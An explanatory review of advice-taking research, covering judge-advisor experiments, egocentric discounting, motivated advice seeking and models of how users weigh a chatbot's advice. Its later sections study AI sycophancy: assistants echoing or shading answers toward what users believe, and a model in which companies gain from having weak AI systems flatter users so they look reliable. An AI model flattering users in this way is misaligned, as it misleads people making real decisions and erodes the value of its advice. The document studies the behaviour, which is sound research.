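# How people choose, question and weigh AI advice when they already want a particular answer

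## How experiments measure the use of advice

Advice-taking research examines how people use someone else's opinion when making a judgement or decision. Psychologists built its main methods around human advisors. Researchers now apply the same methods to artificial intelligence (AI) because people increasingly ask chatbots their questions. Many of those questions are about a choice the person has already half made.

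Suppose a nurse has nearly decided to accept a job in another city. The pay is a little lower, but her sister lives there, and she has already looked at flats. She describes the offer to a chatbot and asks whether moving would be a good idea. The chatbot is encouraging and says that being near family matters a lot, that the pay cut looks manageable, and that she might check the cost of housing first. She accepts the job the next morning.

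Her wish to move could have influenced her at four points. She chose the chatbot as her advisor, though a colleague had moved to the same city and come back. When she asked her question, she mentioned the sister but left out the night shifts. When she weighed the answer, she took the encouragement to heart and skimmed the line about housing. Then she decided, and quite possibly would have decided the same way without advice.

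Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to fit the answer to what the user appears to believe or want, but a pleasing answer does not necessarily change what the user does. Experiments therefore need to measure what people think of advice separately from what they do after it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants make a real donation decision after discussing it with an AI chatbot, with another person, or not at all. Participants rated the AI advisors as more convincing, trustworthy and sycophantic than the human ones, but their donations did not vary with the kind of advisor or with whether they had one.

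Most research on advice examines how people weigh it. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles, of which 68.5% dealt with how people use advice and only 29.4% with how they come to seek it. More than four in five used laboratory experiments, and in most laboratory work, advice appears on the screen whether or not participants want it. These experiments therefore don't measure how someone like the nurse chooses an advisor or words her question.

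### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard design goes back to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). One person, the advisor, gives an opinion, and another, the judge, makes the final decision. The judge answers once before seeing the opinion and once after, and the experimenter compares the two answers.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), for example, thirty students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then answered the same questions again while the computer showed them their own earlier estimate and that of an advisor identified only by a letter. In the paper's sample trial, the student's earlier estimate is 1905 and advisor K's is 1830. The computer drew the advice at random from answers that fifty other people had given in an earlier study. Students could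 use the advice or ignore it. They earned a small bonus for every final answer with a better than average accuracy score, and they never saw the correct dates.

From the three numbers in each trial, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge guesses that a biscuit contains 100 calories, an advisor says 160, and the judge settles on 120. The advice was 60 calories from the judge's first guess, and the judge moved 20 calories towards it, so the weight given to the advice is 20/60, or 0.33. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it fully scores 1, and one who meets the advisor halfway scores 0.5. Because the weight is a proportion, researchers can compare it across estimates in calories, years and kilometres. It is undefined when the advice matches the judge's first guess, because the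 distance between them is zero.

### Why halfway is a good rule

The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so the judge's estimate in the sample trial is 36 years too late and the advisor's is 39 years too early. Their average is off by a year or two. It is that close by luck, but averaging estimates generally reduces error.

Averaging two people's estimates reduces the typical error by nearly 30% if neither person has a systematic bias, their errors are of the same typical size, and they err independently, so that one person's error gives no clue to the other's. Statisticians express the size of such errors as a variance, the average of the squared errors. If each person's error variance is V, the variance of their average is (V + V)/4, or V/2, and the typical error is the square root of that. No other fixed weight does better. Neither person has to be an expert, because the gain comes from their errors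 partly canceling out.

The best weight on advice depends on how accurate the judge and the advisor are. Under the same assumptions, Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, show that it equals the judge's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. If the judge's variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, the best weight is 0.75. Their equations also imply that averaging the two estimates beats the judge's unaided answer as long as the advisor's error variance is less than three times the judge's. A judge who doesn't know which of them is more accurate therefore risks little by averaging.

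The assumption that advice is independent of the judge's estimate is more likely to fail. In another experiment with 76 people, Yaniv had the computer generate advice by adding a fixed number of years to each judge's first answer or subtracting it. The average error fell only from 65.6 to 63.4 years, whereas advice from real people had reduced it by about a fifth. Advice derived from the judge's own estimate repeats the judge's errors, as would advice from an assistant that bases its estimate on the one its user has just typed.

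### Egocentric discounting

Judges usually move much less than halfway toward the advice. In Yaniv's first study the mean weight was 0.27, which on the Suez question would move a judge from 1905 to about 1885. The advisors came from the same population as the judges and were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Their answers were off by 49.6 years on average, compared with about 56 for the judges' first answers. Yet 28 of the 30 judges had an average weight below 0.5.

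Egocentric discounting means giving advice less weight, relative to one's own opinion, than its accuracy warrants. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) based their account of advice on this concept and on reputation, which they found advisors lose more easily than they gain. A low weight is not egocentric discounting if the judge knows more than the advisor. Yaniv's better-informed judges gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less informed gave it 0.33, and some of that difference is reasonable.

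These judges also got most of the benefit of the advice even though they discounted it. Their mean error fell from 56.2 to 44.8 years. The average weight they put on the advice was 0.17 below the average of the best possible weights. Yaniv calculated that adding 0.17 to every judge's weight in every trial would have improved accuracy by another 3 to 6%, too little to distinguish from chance.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) is the largest summary of such experiments. It pooled 346 separate measurements from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants. The mean weight was about 0.39, meaning that judges moved about 39% of the way towards the advice. Only what judges had learned about the advisor's quality had an independent effect on that average. They moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested low quality,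 37% towards those with a neutral description, and 48% towards those whose description suggested high quality. Judges thus treated an advisor they knew nothing about much like a poor one. Even 48% is probably too low for a good advisor, since advice from someone more accurate than the judge should get more than half the weight.

Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, point out that the weights tend to cluster at 0, where judges keep their own answer, at 1, where they take the advisor's, and at 0.5, where they average the two. An average of 0.39 therefore does not describe a typical judge. If 61 judges in a hundred kept their answer and 39 switched completely, the mean would be 0.39 although nobody had moved 39% of the way. According to Bednarik and Schultze, experiments by Soll and Larrick (2009) found that judges chose one of the two answers in nearly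 half of cases and averaged them in only about a fifth. This matters for a decision such as the nurse's, because the same average could come from many people moving slightly towards the advice or from a few reversing their decisions completely.

It is also uncertain how well the figure applies outside the laboratory. Kostopoulou (2026), in the review *Advice taking in medical decision making*, counts discounting among the most consistent findings in the field, but notes that the studies have traditionally used lay people making everyday judgements with little at stake. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied higher stakes in a Norwegian television show whose contestants could win up to 100,000 kroner, about $10,000, by estimating such things as how far a cow walks in a day. Contestants could choose when to ask for help, up to three times, from family or friends, from celebrities, or from the average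 answer of viewers in their home town. The mean weight across 147 pieces of advice was 0.58. They also cite Pálfi and colleagues (2022), who gave general practitioners descriptions of patients with possible signs of cancer and then an algorithm's estimate of the risk. The doctors' mean weight was 0.54.

Neither result shows that people stop discounting advice when the outcome matters. The doctors were judging hypothetical patients, and their advice came from a validated algorithm. On the television show, the advice was an average over hundreds of viewers, which ought to get far more than half the weight. The contestants had also asked for the advice, as chatbot users do, and answering the questions was close to guesswork.

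People appear to give AI advice roughly the same weight as human advice, though the figures depend on how the weight is calculated. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which 69 participants gave a mean weight of 0.38 to an "enterprise" AI, 0.41 to a "personal" AI and 0.44 to a human expert. A statistical model fitted to the same rounds put the weights at 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, with wide margins of error. In the model's estimates, the enterprise AI ranks first instead of last, and all three advisors receive more than half the weight. Small differences between the weights given to human and AI advisors are therefore weak evidence that people treat the two differently.

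### Why people discount advice

Yaniv argues that judges give their own answer more weight because they know the reasons behind it, but see only a number from the advisor. Less knowledgeable judges moved further from their first answers, which fits this explanation because they presumably had fewer reasons for those answers.

In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested whether people stick to their own answers because of their original reasons for them. They asked people online to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them their earlier answers beside those of other participants. On one question, the number labelled as the participant's own was arbitrary, and the number labelled as advice was the participant's real answer. People who rely on their original reasons should have returned to their real answer,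 which would have looked like following the advice almost completely. The 76 who did not notice the switch gave the supposed advice a weight of only 0.39. That was more than the 0.23 they gave to advice on ordinary questions, but some of the difference may have come from familiarity, since they had already entered the number once. A second experiment made both numbers familiar by swapping a participant's answers between two questions, and the weight dropped to 0.26, as participants again stuck to whatever they took to be their own answer.

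Participants might have invented new reasons for the answer on the spot. Trouche and colleagues told another group to answer as quickly as possible and found no less discounting, which they took as evidence against this explanation. The switch is much better evidence than the time pressure, because the hurried group still took 5.4 seconds to answer, compared with 6.3 seconds for a comparison group, and five seconds is enough to think of a reason.

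People tend to overrate their own abilities, which may also explain why they discount advice. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared this explanation with Yaniv's and concluded that neither adequately accounts for the weight people give their own estimates. According to Trouche and colleagues, participants in that experiment did overrate their ability, but they still discounted advice after the analysis accounted for this. Soll and Mannes also found that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates, yet averaged when combining other people's, so ignorance of averaging cannot fully explain the discounting.

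A third view is that discounting advice is a mistake only in the laboratory, where advisors have nothing to gain from misleading anyone. Outside it, they often do, and a person who gave every stranger's opinion as much weight as their own would be easy to exploit. Trouche and colleagues argue that people have evolved a default preference for their own view, which trust or a good argument can overcome. Jaquiery takes a similar position in the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, and tested whether people adjust to an advisor's apparent motives. Participants dated historical events with help from two advisors whose advice came from the same formula. The instructions described one as giving the best advice it could and the other as sometimes trying to lead people away from the correct answer. Even when participants judged the advice honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67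 if it came from the trustworthy advisor and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one.

The exact figures mean little because only 17 participants were left after exclusions, but they do show that people do not always discount advice. Participants moved well over halfway from their first answers toward the advice when told that the advisor was on their side. They were right to, because the advice was off by about 8 years on average and their first answers by 19. An experiment with date estimates cannot settle whether people evolved to be cautious about advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* points out that the explanations for discounting don't exclude one another, and adds anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting number.

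### Leanings and preferred answers

All the judges in these experiments had an initial leaning, an answer they favoured for whatever reason before the advice arrived, but hardly any can have had a preferred answer, one they wanted to be right or wanted permission to act on. A student who guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, or estimates the calories in a biscuit, has no reason to want that guess to be right. If accurate answers earn a bonus, the student wants the true figure. Yaniv used this feature of the design to argue against commitment as a cause of discounting, because the judges answered in private, did not have to justify themselves, and lost no face by changing their minds.

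The experiments therefore found discounting in people who had an initial opinion but did not want a particular answer to be right. The nurse thinks the move is a good idea and also wants it to be one. If she dismissed a warning about housing costs, an observer could not tell whether she was trusting her own judgement, as Yaniv's students did, or protecting a plan she liked. Her decision is also a yes or a no, so researchers could not measure how far she moved from a first estimate towards the advice, and it depends partly on what she cares about. Yaniv noted that the case for combining opinions is clear for matters of fact but much less clear for matters of taste.

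People can even lean toward one answer while wanting the opposite one. A man waiting for a biopsy result, for example, might think he probably has cancer and badly want to be wrong. He puts the chance at 70%. A chatbot tells him that for someone of his age and symptoms it is nearer 20%, and he lowers his estimate to 30%. His weight of advice is 0.8, far above anything in the usual experiments. That could mean he is unusually willing to let contrary advice change his mind, or that he was eager for good news. To tell which, an experimenter would have to know what he hoped for as well as what he believed, and see how he responded if the chatbot said 90%.

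## The view that people ask for advice to confirm a choice

One account of why people ask for advice centres on hopes like this man's. It holds that people often consult someone when they have already half made a choice and want to hear that it is a good one. They may not realise this. The nurse could honestly say that she asked whether to move, even though she picked an advisor and worded her question in ways that made a yes likely.

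### Motivated reasoning

This view rests on a theory from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda argued that people sometimes reason to find the correct conclusion and sometimes to reach a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't find enough support. Their preference affects which memories and facts they look for and which rules they use to judge them. Because the facts they find are often real, people believe they are being objective and don't notice that they could have built an equally good case for the opposite conclusion if they had wanted it.

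In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine raised the risk of a disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, caffeine consumption made no such difference. Men and women presumably started with similar beliefs about caffeine, so the heavy-consuming women probably doubted the article because they didn't want it to be true. This comparison separates a preferred answer from an initial leaning, which the date-guessing experiments could not do.

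Thomas Gilovich, another psychologist, wrote in *How We Know What Isn't So* (1991) that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a claim they welcome and "Must I believe this?" of one they don't. Because almost any claim has some evidence for it and hardly any evidence is beyond dispute, people can usually accept the claims they welcome and reject the ones they don't. When the chatbot says the pay cut looks manageable, the nurse needs only one reason to agree. If her colleague warned her about the city, she could dismiss the warning by deciding that the colleague had been unlucky with the ward.

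### Why advice is useful to someone who has half decided

People can collect supporting reasons on their own, but an advisor's agreement also reassures them. Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2005), in *Giving Advice or Making Decisions in Someone Else's Place*, recount Sniezek and Buckley's finding that judges who had no information of their own and depended entirely on two advisors were the most confident of all when the advisors agreed. Such confidence can be useful. Jonas and colleagues note that people who strengthen their case for a choice are less likely to stay stuck, and carry it out with more energy.

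Advice also helps people justify their choices to others. Jonas and colleagues cite research showing that people get less blame for their actions if they can give good reasons for them. "I asked around and everyone thought it made sense" is a better explanation to a disappointed manager than "I wanted to go". Under Kunda's theory, someone else's agreement is especially useful because the case for a choice has to persuade a neutral observer, and an advisor can pass for one.

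If the choice turns out badly, the advisor can take some of the blame. The title of Harvey and Fischer's 1997 paper lists "sharing responsibility" as one purpose of advice. According to Jonas and colleagues, Harvey and Fischer found that people depend more on advisors when a decision is important. This could equally be because people want to share the blame or because they want to get important decisions right.

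An advisor who objects to the move gives the nurse none of this, so she has a reason, whether or not she knows it, to ask someone who will approve.

### Gordon and Schweitzer's five studies

Alexis Gordon and Maurice Schweitzer of the Wharton School tested the account in *Motivated Advice Seeking* (2025), a working paper that Gordon's CV lists as under review. They analysed real requests for advice on Reddit and ran controlled experiments. According to The Irish Times' *The truth about financial advice*, the dilemmas included whether to quit a job, how to cover medical bills, and whether to renovate a kitchen. These are much closer to the nurse's decision than to a question about the date of the Suez Canal. TEBI's *Confirmation bias in financial advice* (2025), an article for investors and their advisers, reports the main figures but not the sample sizes.

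In one experiment, according to TEBI, participants were 43% more likely to consult an advisor if they thought that person would favour the option they already preferred. If they were choosing between one likely supporter and one likely opponent, this could mean about 59 in a hundred chose the supporter and 41 the opponent, or about 72 and 28 if the figure is a gap in percentage points. On either reading, many people consulted the advisor they expected to disagree with them.

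When people asked about dilemmas they were really facing, they gave an average of 0.32 more reasons for the option they preferred than for the alternatives, or about one extra reason in every three requests. This is weak evidence that they wanted confirmation. People usually prefer an option partly because they see more reasons for it, so a fair account of their thinking would lean the same way. A better test would compare the reasons people give an advisor with the ones they have in mind. The nurse, for example, knew about the night shifts and left them out. But even an omission like hers might not come from a wish for confirmation. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, propose that people who have thought hard about a decision share their own view because it comes to mind most easily.

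Advisors correctly identified the preferred option 63% of the time. Guessing between two options would be right 50% of the time, so 63% is what we would expect if advisors could tell in about a quarter of cases and guessed in the rest. They recommended the preferred option 70% of the time. TEBI describes this as advisors obliging the people who asked, and The Irish Times quotes the paper's description of such advice as "co-created by both motivated advisees and motivated advisers".

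Judging by those two percentages, advisors didn't always recommend what they thought the person wanted. If both percentages cover the same requests, each with two options, advisors who always did so would have endorsed the preferred option 63% of the time, not 70%. So in at least 7% of cases, an advisor endorsed the preferred option while thinking that the person wanted the other one, perhaps because the preferred option was better or the request contained better arguments for it. If the 70% instead covers only advisors who had guessed correctly, three in ten of them knew what the person wanted and still recommended something else.

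People who received advice that matched their preference became more confident, were more satisfied with the advice, and rated it as more useful. This fits the confirmation view, but it also fits almost any other, since a person who thinks quitting is the best option will naturally think advice to quit is good. People can also rate advice more highly without deciding differently, as Maier and colleagues found with donations. The Irish Times reports that confidence rises while the quality of decisions doesn't, and TEBI warns that agreeable advice may make decisions worse. Neither article explains how the studies measured quality, which is hard to do for a choice such as whether to renovate a kitchen. There is therefore better evidence for the effect on confidence than for any harm to the decisions.

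### Do advisors search more evenly?

If people look mainly for support when they decide for themselves, an outsider could correct the imbalance. Jonas and colleagues tested this with 61 students at the University of Munich. Pairs of students talked for a few minutes about gambling, and then one, the client, chose between a bottle of champagne and a lottery ticket. The other, the advisor, tried to work out which present the client would like. Some advisors only recommended a present, while others chose one that their client had to accept. Advisors who matched the client's own preference won both presents.

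Everyone made a provisional choice and then saw the titles of 16 short arguments, half for that choice and half against it. They could pick as many as they wanted to read. A second experiment, with 60 students who all acted as advisors, replaced the champagne with wine and the arguments with facts about the two presents. Half expected to meet their client again and explain themselves, while the rest knew they would leave separately.

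| Experiment | Who was searching | Supporting items chosen | Conflicting items chosen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People choosing for themselves | 3.97 | 0.97 | +3.00 |
| 1 | Advisors making a recommendation | 3.29 | 1.71 | +1.57 |
| 1 | Advisors making a binding choice | 5.13 | 0.94 | +4.19 |
| 2 | Recommendation, would meet client | 2.20 | 1.27 | +0.93 |
| 2 | Recommendation, would not meet client | 3.20 | 1.67 | +1.53 |
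| 2 | Binding choice, would meet client | 3.60 | 1.47 | +2.13 |
| 2 | Binding choice, would not meet client | 1.60 | 2.80 | −1.20 |

People choosing for themselves picked about four supporting items for every conflicting one. Advisors who only made a recommendation were more balanced, although they still leaned towards their first choice. This supports the idea that people look for confirmation when the decision is their own, but the gap could also arise because people know their own taste in presents. Advisors did not know their clients' taste well after a few minutes of talking to them about gambling, and only 16 of 27 picked the present their client wanted, so they had more reason to look at both sides.

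The second experiment is better evidence that a motive can bias a search. All the advisors knew similarly little, and the experimenters varied only whether the choice was binding and whether the advisor would have to explain it to the client. When the choice was binding, advisors who expected to meet the client looked mostly for support for it, while those who didn't looked mostly for objections. Jonas and colleagues concluded that the advisors who expected a meeting were collecting reasons to show the client, not trying to convince themselves. Each group had only 15 people, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The participants were also all advisors, so the experiment shows that needing a justification can bias a search, but not how often people ask for advice because they need one.

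Having to justify a decision doesn't always have this effect. Jonas and colleagues cite evidence that people search more fairly when they must explain how they reached a decision than when they must defend the decision itself. By that reasoning, the nurse would look harder for drawbacks if she expected her sister to ask how she had checked the offer rather than why moving was right.

A balanced search doesn't guarantee balanced advice. In Jonas and Frey (2003), participants playing travel agents searched more evenly than people deciding for themselves, but then passed on more of the information that supported their recommendation. Participants advising as friends presented both sides.

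### What the view predicts

The confirmation view makes a prediction about each of the four points at which the nurse's wish could have affected the outcome.

| Step | What people should do if they want confirmation | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an advisor | Ask someone likely to agree, even when a more accurate advisor is available, and ask someone else after a no | People choose the more accurate advisor, whatever they expect to hear |
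| Asking | Tell the advisor more of what favours the preferred answer than they would write down for themselves | Requests contain the same balance of reasons as private notes |
| Weighing the answer | Give welcome advice more weight than unwelcome advice of the same quality | Both kinds get equal weight |
| Deciding | Usually stick with the preferred answer, and feel surer of it | Warnings change decisions as readily as encouragement does |

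Kunda's theory implies that a few people should change their minds after a strong warning, because at some point they can no longer build a believable case for what they want. Such changes would therefore not refute the view that people ask for advice to confirm a choice.

The view is least clear about whether confirmation affects what people decide. If the nurse had already made up her mind, the chatbot's encouragement made her feel better without changing her decision, but if she needed permission before she could act, it might be why she went ahead. She was looking for confirmation in both cases, so evidence that people look for it doesn't by itself show how much an agreeable advisor influences them.

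People's own accounts of why they ask for advice don't fit the confirmation view well. *Seeker beware* (Blunden et al., 2019) found that people asking for advice see it as a way to gather information and widen their options, while advisors think they are being asked to narrow the options down. This is only weak evidence against the confirmation view, because people who reason towards a conclusion they want are thought to believe they are inquiring openly. But since the view can explain away any sincere report, it needs support from evidence of how people behave.

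The same nine studies suggest another reason to avoid a likely critic. Advisors thought less of people who ignored their advice, and distanced themselves from people when they learned that they had consulted others. The nurse might avoid her colleague because she expects to ignore the advice and doesn't want to cause offence. She can't offend a chatbot, and she can easily ask it again if she doesn't like the answer. Other people ask for advice partly for the sake of their relationship with the advisor. In *Cultural Variations in Reasons for Advice Seeking*, East Asian participants gave such reasons more often than Euro-Canadians, who more often said they wanted information.

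### When the agreeing advisor seems better informed

People who believe something tend to think that anyone who shares the belief is right, so they may choose an adviser who agrees with them without wanting to hear yes. Agreement can sometimes be a reasonable sign of accuracy. The finance professor Antoinette Schoar told MIT Sloan about investors who overestimate how much they know. They think they can do well by actively managing their portfolios, look for advisers who recommend active management, and resist good advice to invest passively. These investors may badly want active management to work, but they would behave the same way if they merely believed that it did.

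Researchers can test this view by varying how often advisors agree with a person separately from how often they are right, as *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) does. Feedback matters in such a design because people who see the correct answers can learn which advisor to trust, as Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice* points out. If they still prefer the agreeable advisor after learning that the other one is more accurate, they want something besides accuracy. An experimenter could also pay people for choosing the more accurate advisor. Those who sincerely think the agreeable one is better informed have no reason to switch, so if many do switch, they probably doubted that advisor all along.

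If nobody switches, the question stays open, because a wish can produce a sincere belief. The nurse might believe that the chatbot knows more than her colleague because she expects the chatbot to approve. To detect this, researchers have to change what people want without first changing what they know. They could randomly assign participants to earn a bonus if a certain answer turns out to be true, then record whom the participants ask and whom they consider well informed. Comparing existing groups is less conclusive. Lyn Van Swol, who studies advice at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes how wishful thinking can make sports fans dismiss valuable advice from people who don't share their loyalties, but fans may also know things about their team that outsiders don't.

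Studying people who hope they are wrong would be just as informative. Consider a man waiting for a biopsy result who thinks he probably has cancer. He would choose a doctor who shares his pessimism if he wanted whoever seemed best informed to him, but one known for optimism if he wanted good news, even though he would have good reason to think that doctor was wrong.

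## The view that agreement is evidence and that users can discount flattery

A man waiting for a biopsy result could be right to trust a doctor who shares his pessimism, even if he has only his own opinion to judge the doctor by. Two people who know a subject will often give the same correct answer, so someone who keeps agreeing with a competent judge is probably competent too.

The main alternative to the confirmation view holds that an advisor's agreement is evidence. It adds that people who know an advisor flatters them can allow for the flattery, so a sycophantic assistant may do less harm than its answers suggest.

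### What agreement reveals about an advisor

Take questions with two possible answers. A judge gets a share p of them right, an advisor gets a share q right, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right, which has probability pq. They also agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give, and that has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding the two gives

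agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A judge who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62.6% of questions, and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54.2%. Agreement rises with the advisor's accuracy as long as the judge does better than chance. She can therefore tell which advisor is more accurate by counting how often each agrees with her, without learning the correct answers.

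She needs to ask a lot of questions to do this. After a hundred with each advisor, there is about an 87% chance that the better one has agreed with her more often. After only ten, there is a 44% chance that the worse one has agreed at least as often. Someone like the nurse, who asks a chatbot a single question, learns very little about the chatbot from its agreement.

A judge can learn faster by paying attention to the questions she feels sure about. If she is right 95% of the time on those, the two advisors' agreement rates are 77% and 59%, a gap of 18 points instead of 8. On questions where she is nearly guessing and is right only 55% of the time, the gap shrinks to 2 points. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people judge advisors this way, losing some trust in an advisor who disagrees with them and much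 more if they were confident in their own answer.

In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes, shown for about a sixth of a second, contained more dots. The difficulty adjusted so that participants would be right about 71% of the time, as in the dots task that Jaquiery and Yeung later used. Four computerised advisors took turns giving opinions. Two were right on 80% of trials and two on 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the other half got no feedback on individual answers. Across the whole sample, people rated the more accurate advisors as more competent, and feedback had no clear effect on this. But among the 23 people without feedback, the difference might be due to chance (p = 0.07). The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about people who never find out whether their advisor was right, as often happens outside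 the laboratory.

Pescetelli and Yeung also note that people who treat the agreement rate as the advisor's accuracy will underrate good advisors, unless they are always right themselves. The judge above would estimate her advisor's accuracy at 63% when it is actually 80%. This mistake could contribute to egocentric discounting, since it makes other people look less competent than they are.

All this depends on the judge and the advisor making their mistakes independently. Two people who read the same misleading article will agree and both be wrong, and each will think the other is well informed. An advisor who adjusts the answer to suit the listener deliberately creates the same problem.

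### Why sources that fit expectations seem better

People can also judge a source from a single answer, using what they already believe about the question. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) considered someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires (a Bayesian) and doesn't know how good a source is. They found that she will think more highly of the source if its reports match what she expected.

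Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a medicine is safe. She finds a website whose answers are either always correct or chosen by coin toss, and she thinks the two equally likely. An always-correct site would contradict her 10% of the time, because that is how often she expects to be wrong, and a coin-toss site would contradict her 50% of the time. The probability that the site is always correct therefore rises from 50% to 64% if it says the medicine is safe, and falls to 17% if it says the medicine is dangerous.

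This calculation doesn't depend on whether she wants the medicine to be safe, and it would be the same if she were hoping to sue the manufacturer. But her conclusion is only as reliable as the 90% she started with. If she had no good reason to be so sure, she would be dismissing the well-informed site because of her own mistake.

Gentzkow and Shapiro used this result to explain why news companies slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs. The companies do this to build a reputation for quality, even though the slant can leave everyone in the market worse off. The model predicts less slant when customers get independent evidence of the truth. By the same logic, a chatbot would gain most from agreeing on questions that its users can't check, such as whether the nurse would have been happier if she had stayed.

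Agreement is a sign of quality only for some types of question. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, studied answers that are estimates, such as a rent or a date, rather than choices between two options. An honest but poorly informed assistant should stay close to what the user already thinks, because it has little to add. An answer far from the user's view therefore suggests that the assistant knows something, so a company that wanted a weak model to look reliable would have it exaggerate.

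In their model, sycophancy becomes worthwhile for a company if people check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. A check tends to expose a weak AI model, so the company has a reason to keep its answers close to what the user expects, even though nobody rewards it for agreeing. This result is purely mathematical and takes people's checking habits as given. Still, it means users who look things up only when an answer surprises them could encourage flattery without enjoying it.

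### An assistant that sometimes echoes its user

Suppose the nurse thinks she could afford a flat near the new hospital, and that she is right about such things 71% of the time. She tells an assistant this. With probability s, it repeats her view whether or not she is right. Otherwise it gives its own independent answer, which is right with probability q.

If she is right, the assistant will agree with probability s + (1 − s)q. If she is wrong, it will agree with probability s + (1 − s)(1 − q). Bayes' rule says that agreement should multiply the odds that she is right by the ratio of the two:

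[s + (1 − s)q] / [s + (1 − s)(1 − q)]

Her starting odds are 0.71 to 0.29, or about 2.4 to 1. The table shows what she should conclude if the assistant's own answers are right 80% of the time.

| | Assistant never echoes (s = 0) | Assistant echoes half the time (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of agreement on the odds | Multiplied by 4 | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| Probability she is right after agreement | 0.91 | 0.79 |
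| Effect of disagreement on the odds | Divided by 4 | Divided by 4 |
| Probability she is right after disagreement | 0.38 | 0.38 |

When an assistant sometimes echoes the user's view instead of giving its own answer, its agreement becomes much less informative. Its disagreement remains as informative as before, because it can only disagree when it gives its own answer. A user who knows how often the assistant echoes her should therefore discount its agreement and take its disagreement at full value. The confirmation view predicts that users will do the opposite.

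If the nurse thinks the assistant never echoes her, she will be 91% sure of her answer after it agrees, when she should be 79% sure. She would make the same choice if she knew about the echoing, because in both cases she keeps her answer when the assistant agrees and switches when it disagrees. Her final answer will be right 75.5% of the time, compared with 71% on her own and 80% with an assistant that never echoes. The echoing therefore halves the benefit of the advice, even if she knows about it.

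Overconfidence does harm when another decision depends on it, such as whether she visits any flats before she resigns from her job. It also grows if she keeps asking. A naive user who treats three agreeing answers as independent will be more than 99% sure, but if the second and third only repeat the first, she should still be 79% sure.

She could notice the flattery if she counted how often the assistant agreed with her. She is right on 71% of questions, so an independent advisor can't agree with her more often than that, even if it is always right. The assistant that echoes her half the time agrees with her on 81% of questions, which should make her suspicious. But an assistant that echoes her a fifth of the time agrees on 70%, and if she assumed its answers were independent, she would calculate that it was 98% accurate. Overrating herself would also hide the flattery. If she thought she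 was right 90% of the time, the assistant that echoes her half the time would look 89% accurate.

### Users who subtract the flattery

An assistant may shift its answer towards the user's view without abandoning its own. In an appendix to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann present a model in which users can correct for this. The assistant has an honest estimate and adds a fixed amount in the direction the user already leans. Users who know roughly how much it adds subtract that amount, then combine the result with their own view.

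For example, two people are deciding what share of their savings to put into stocks. One leans towards 70% and the other towards 30%, and the assistant's honest estimate is 55%. It shades its advice 10 points towards each person's view, recommending 65% to the first and 45% to the second. Both expect 10 points of flattery and subtract it, so both arrive at 55%. If they weight this figure equally with their own view, they end up at 62.5% and 42.5%. Each received advice that leaned their way, but the gap between them has fallen from 40 points to 20.

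In general, the advice changes the gap by

weight of the corrected advice × [2 × (actual flattery − expected flattery) − original gap]

If users are right on average about the amount of flattery, the first term in the brackets averages out to zero and advice brings them closer together. If they expect the assistant to shade its advice by 10 points and it shades it by 20, they take the extra 10 as real evidence for their own side and end up 30 points apart instead of 20. The same happens to naive users who expect no flattery and get 10 points of it. Advice pushes users further apart than they began only if they underestimate the flattery by more than half the original gap, here 20 points.

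Flattery still makes advice less useful if users can't predict how much of it each answer contains. They know that any correction may be off, so they give the advice less weight. If their own uncertainty, the assistant's error and the unpredictable part of the flattery all have the same variance, the best weight for the corrected advice falls from a half to a third.

The model is more optimistic than the echoing example because, in the model, flattery shifts the assistant's answer by a known amount, which the user can subtract to recover the honest estimate. She can't recover anything from an echo, because it never contained the assistant's own answer. Real assistants may do either. If an assistant describes bad plans as merely risky, a user who is used to this can read "risky" as "bad". But she can't learn whether her plan is good from an assistant that praises every plan in the same words.

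In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, advice from a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The effect was smaller among people who used AI less than once a week, which Conlon and Schwardmann see as a sign that inexperienced users are naive about flattery. But these users also rated the conversations as less useful, so they may have given the advice less weight, which in the model would also leave them further apart.

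### When users don't know that the evidence follows their guess

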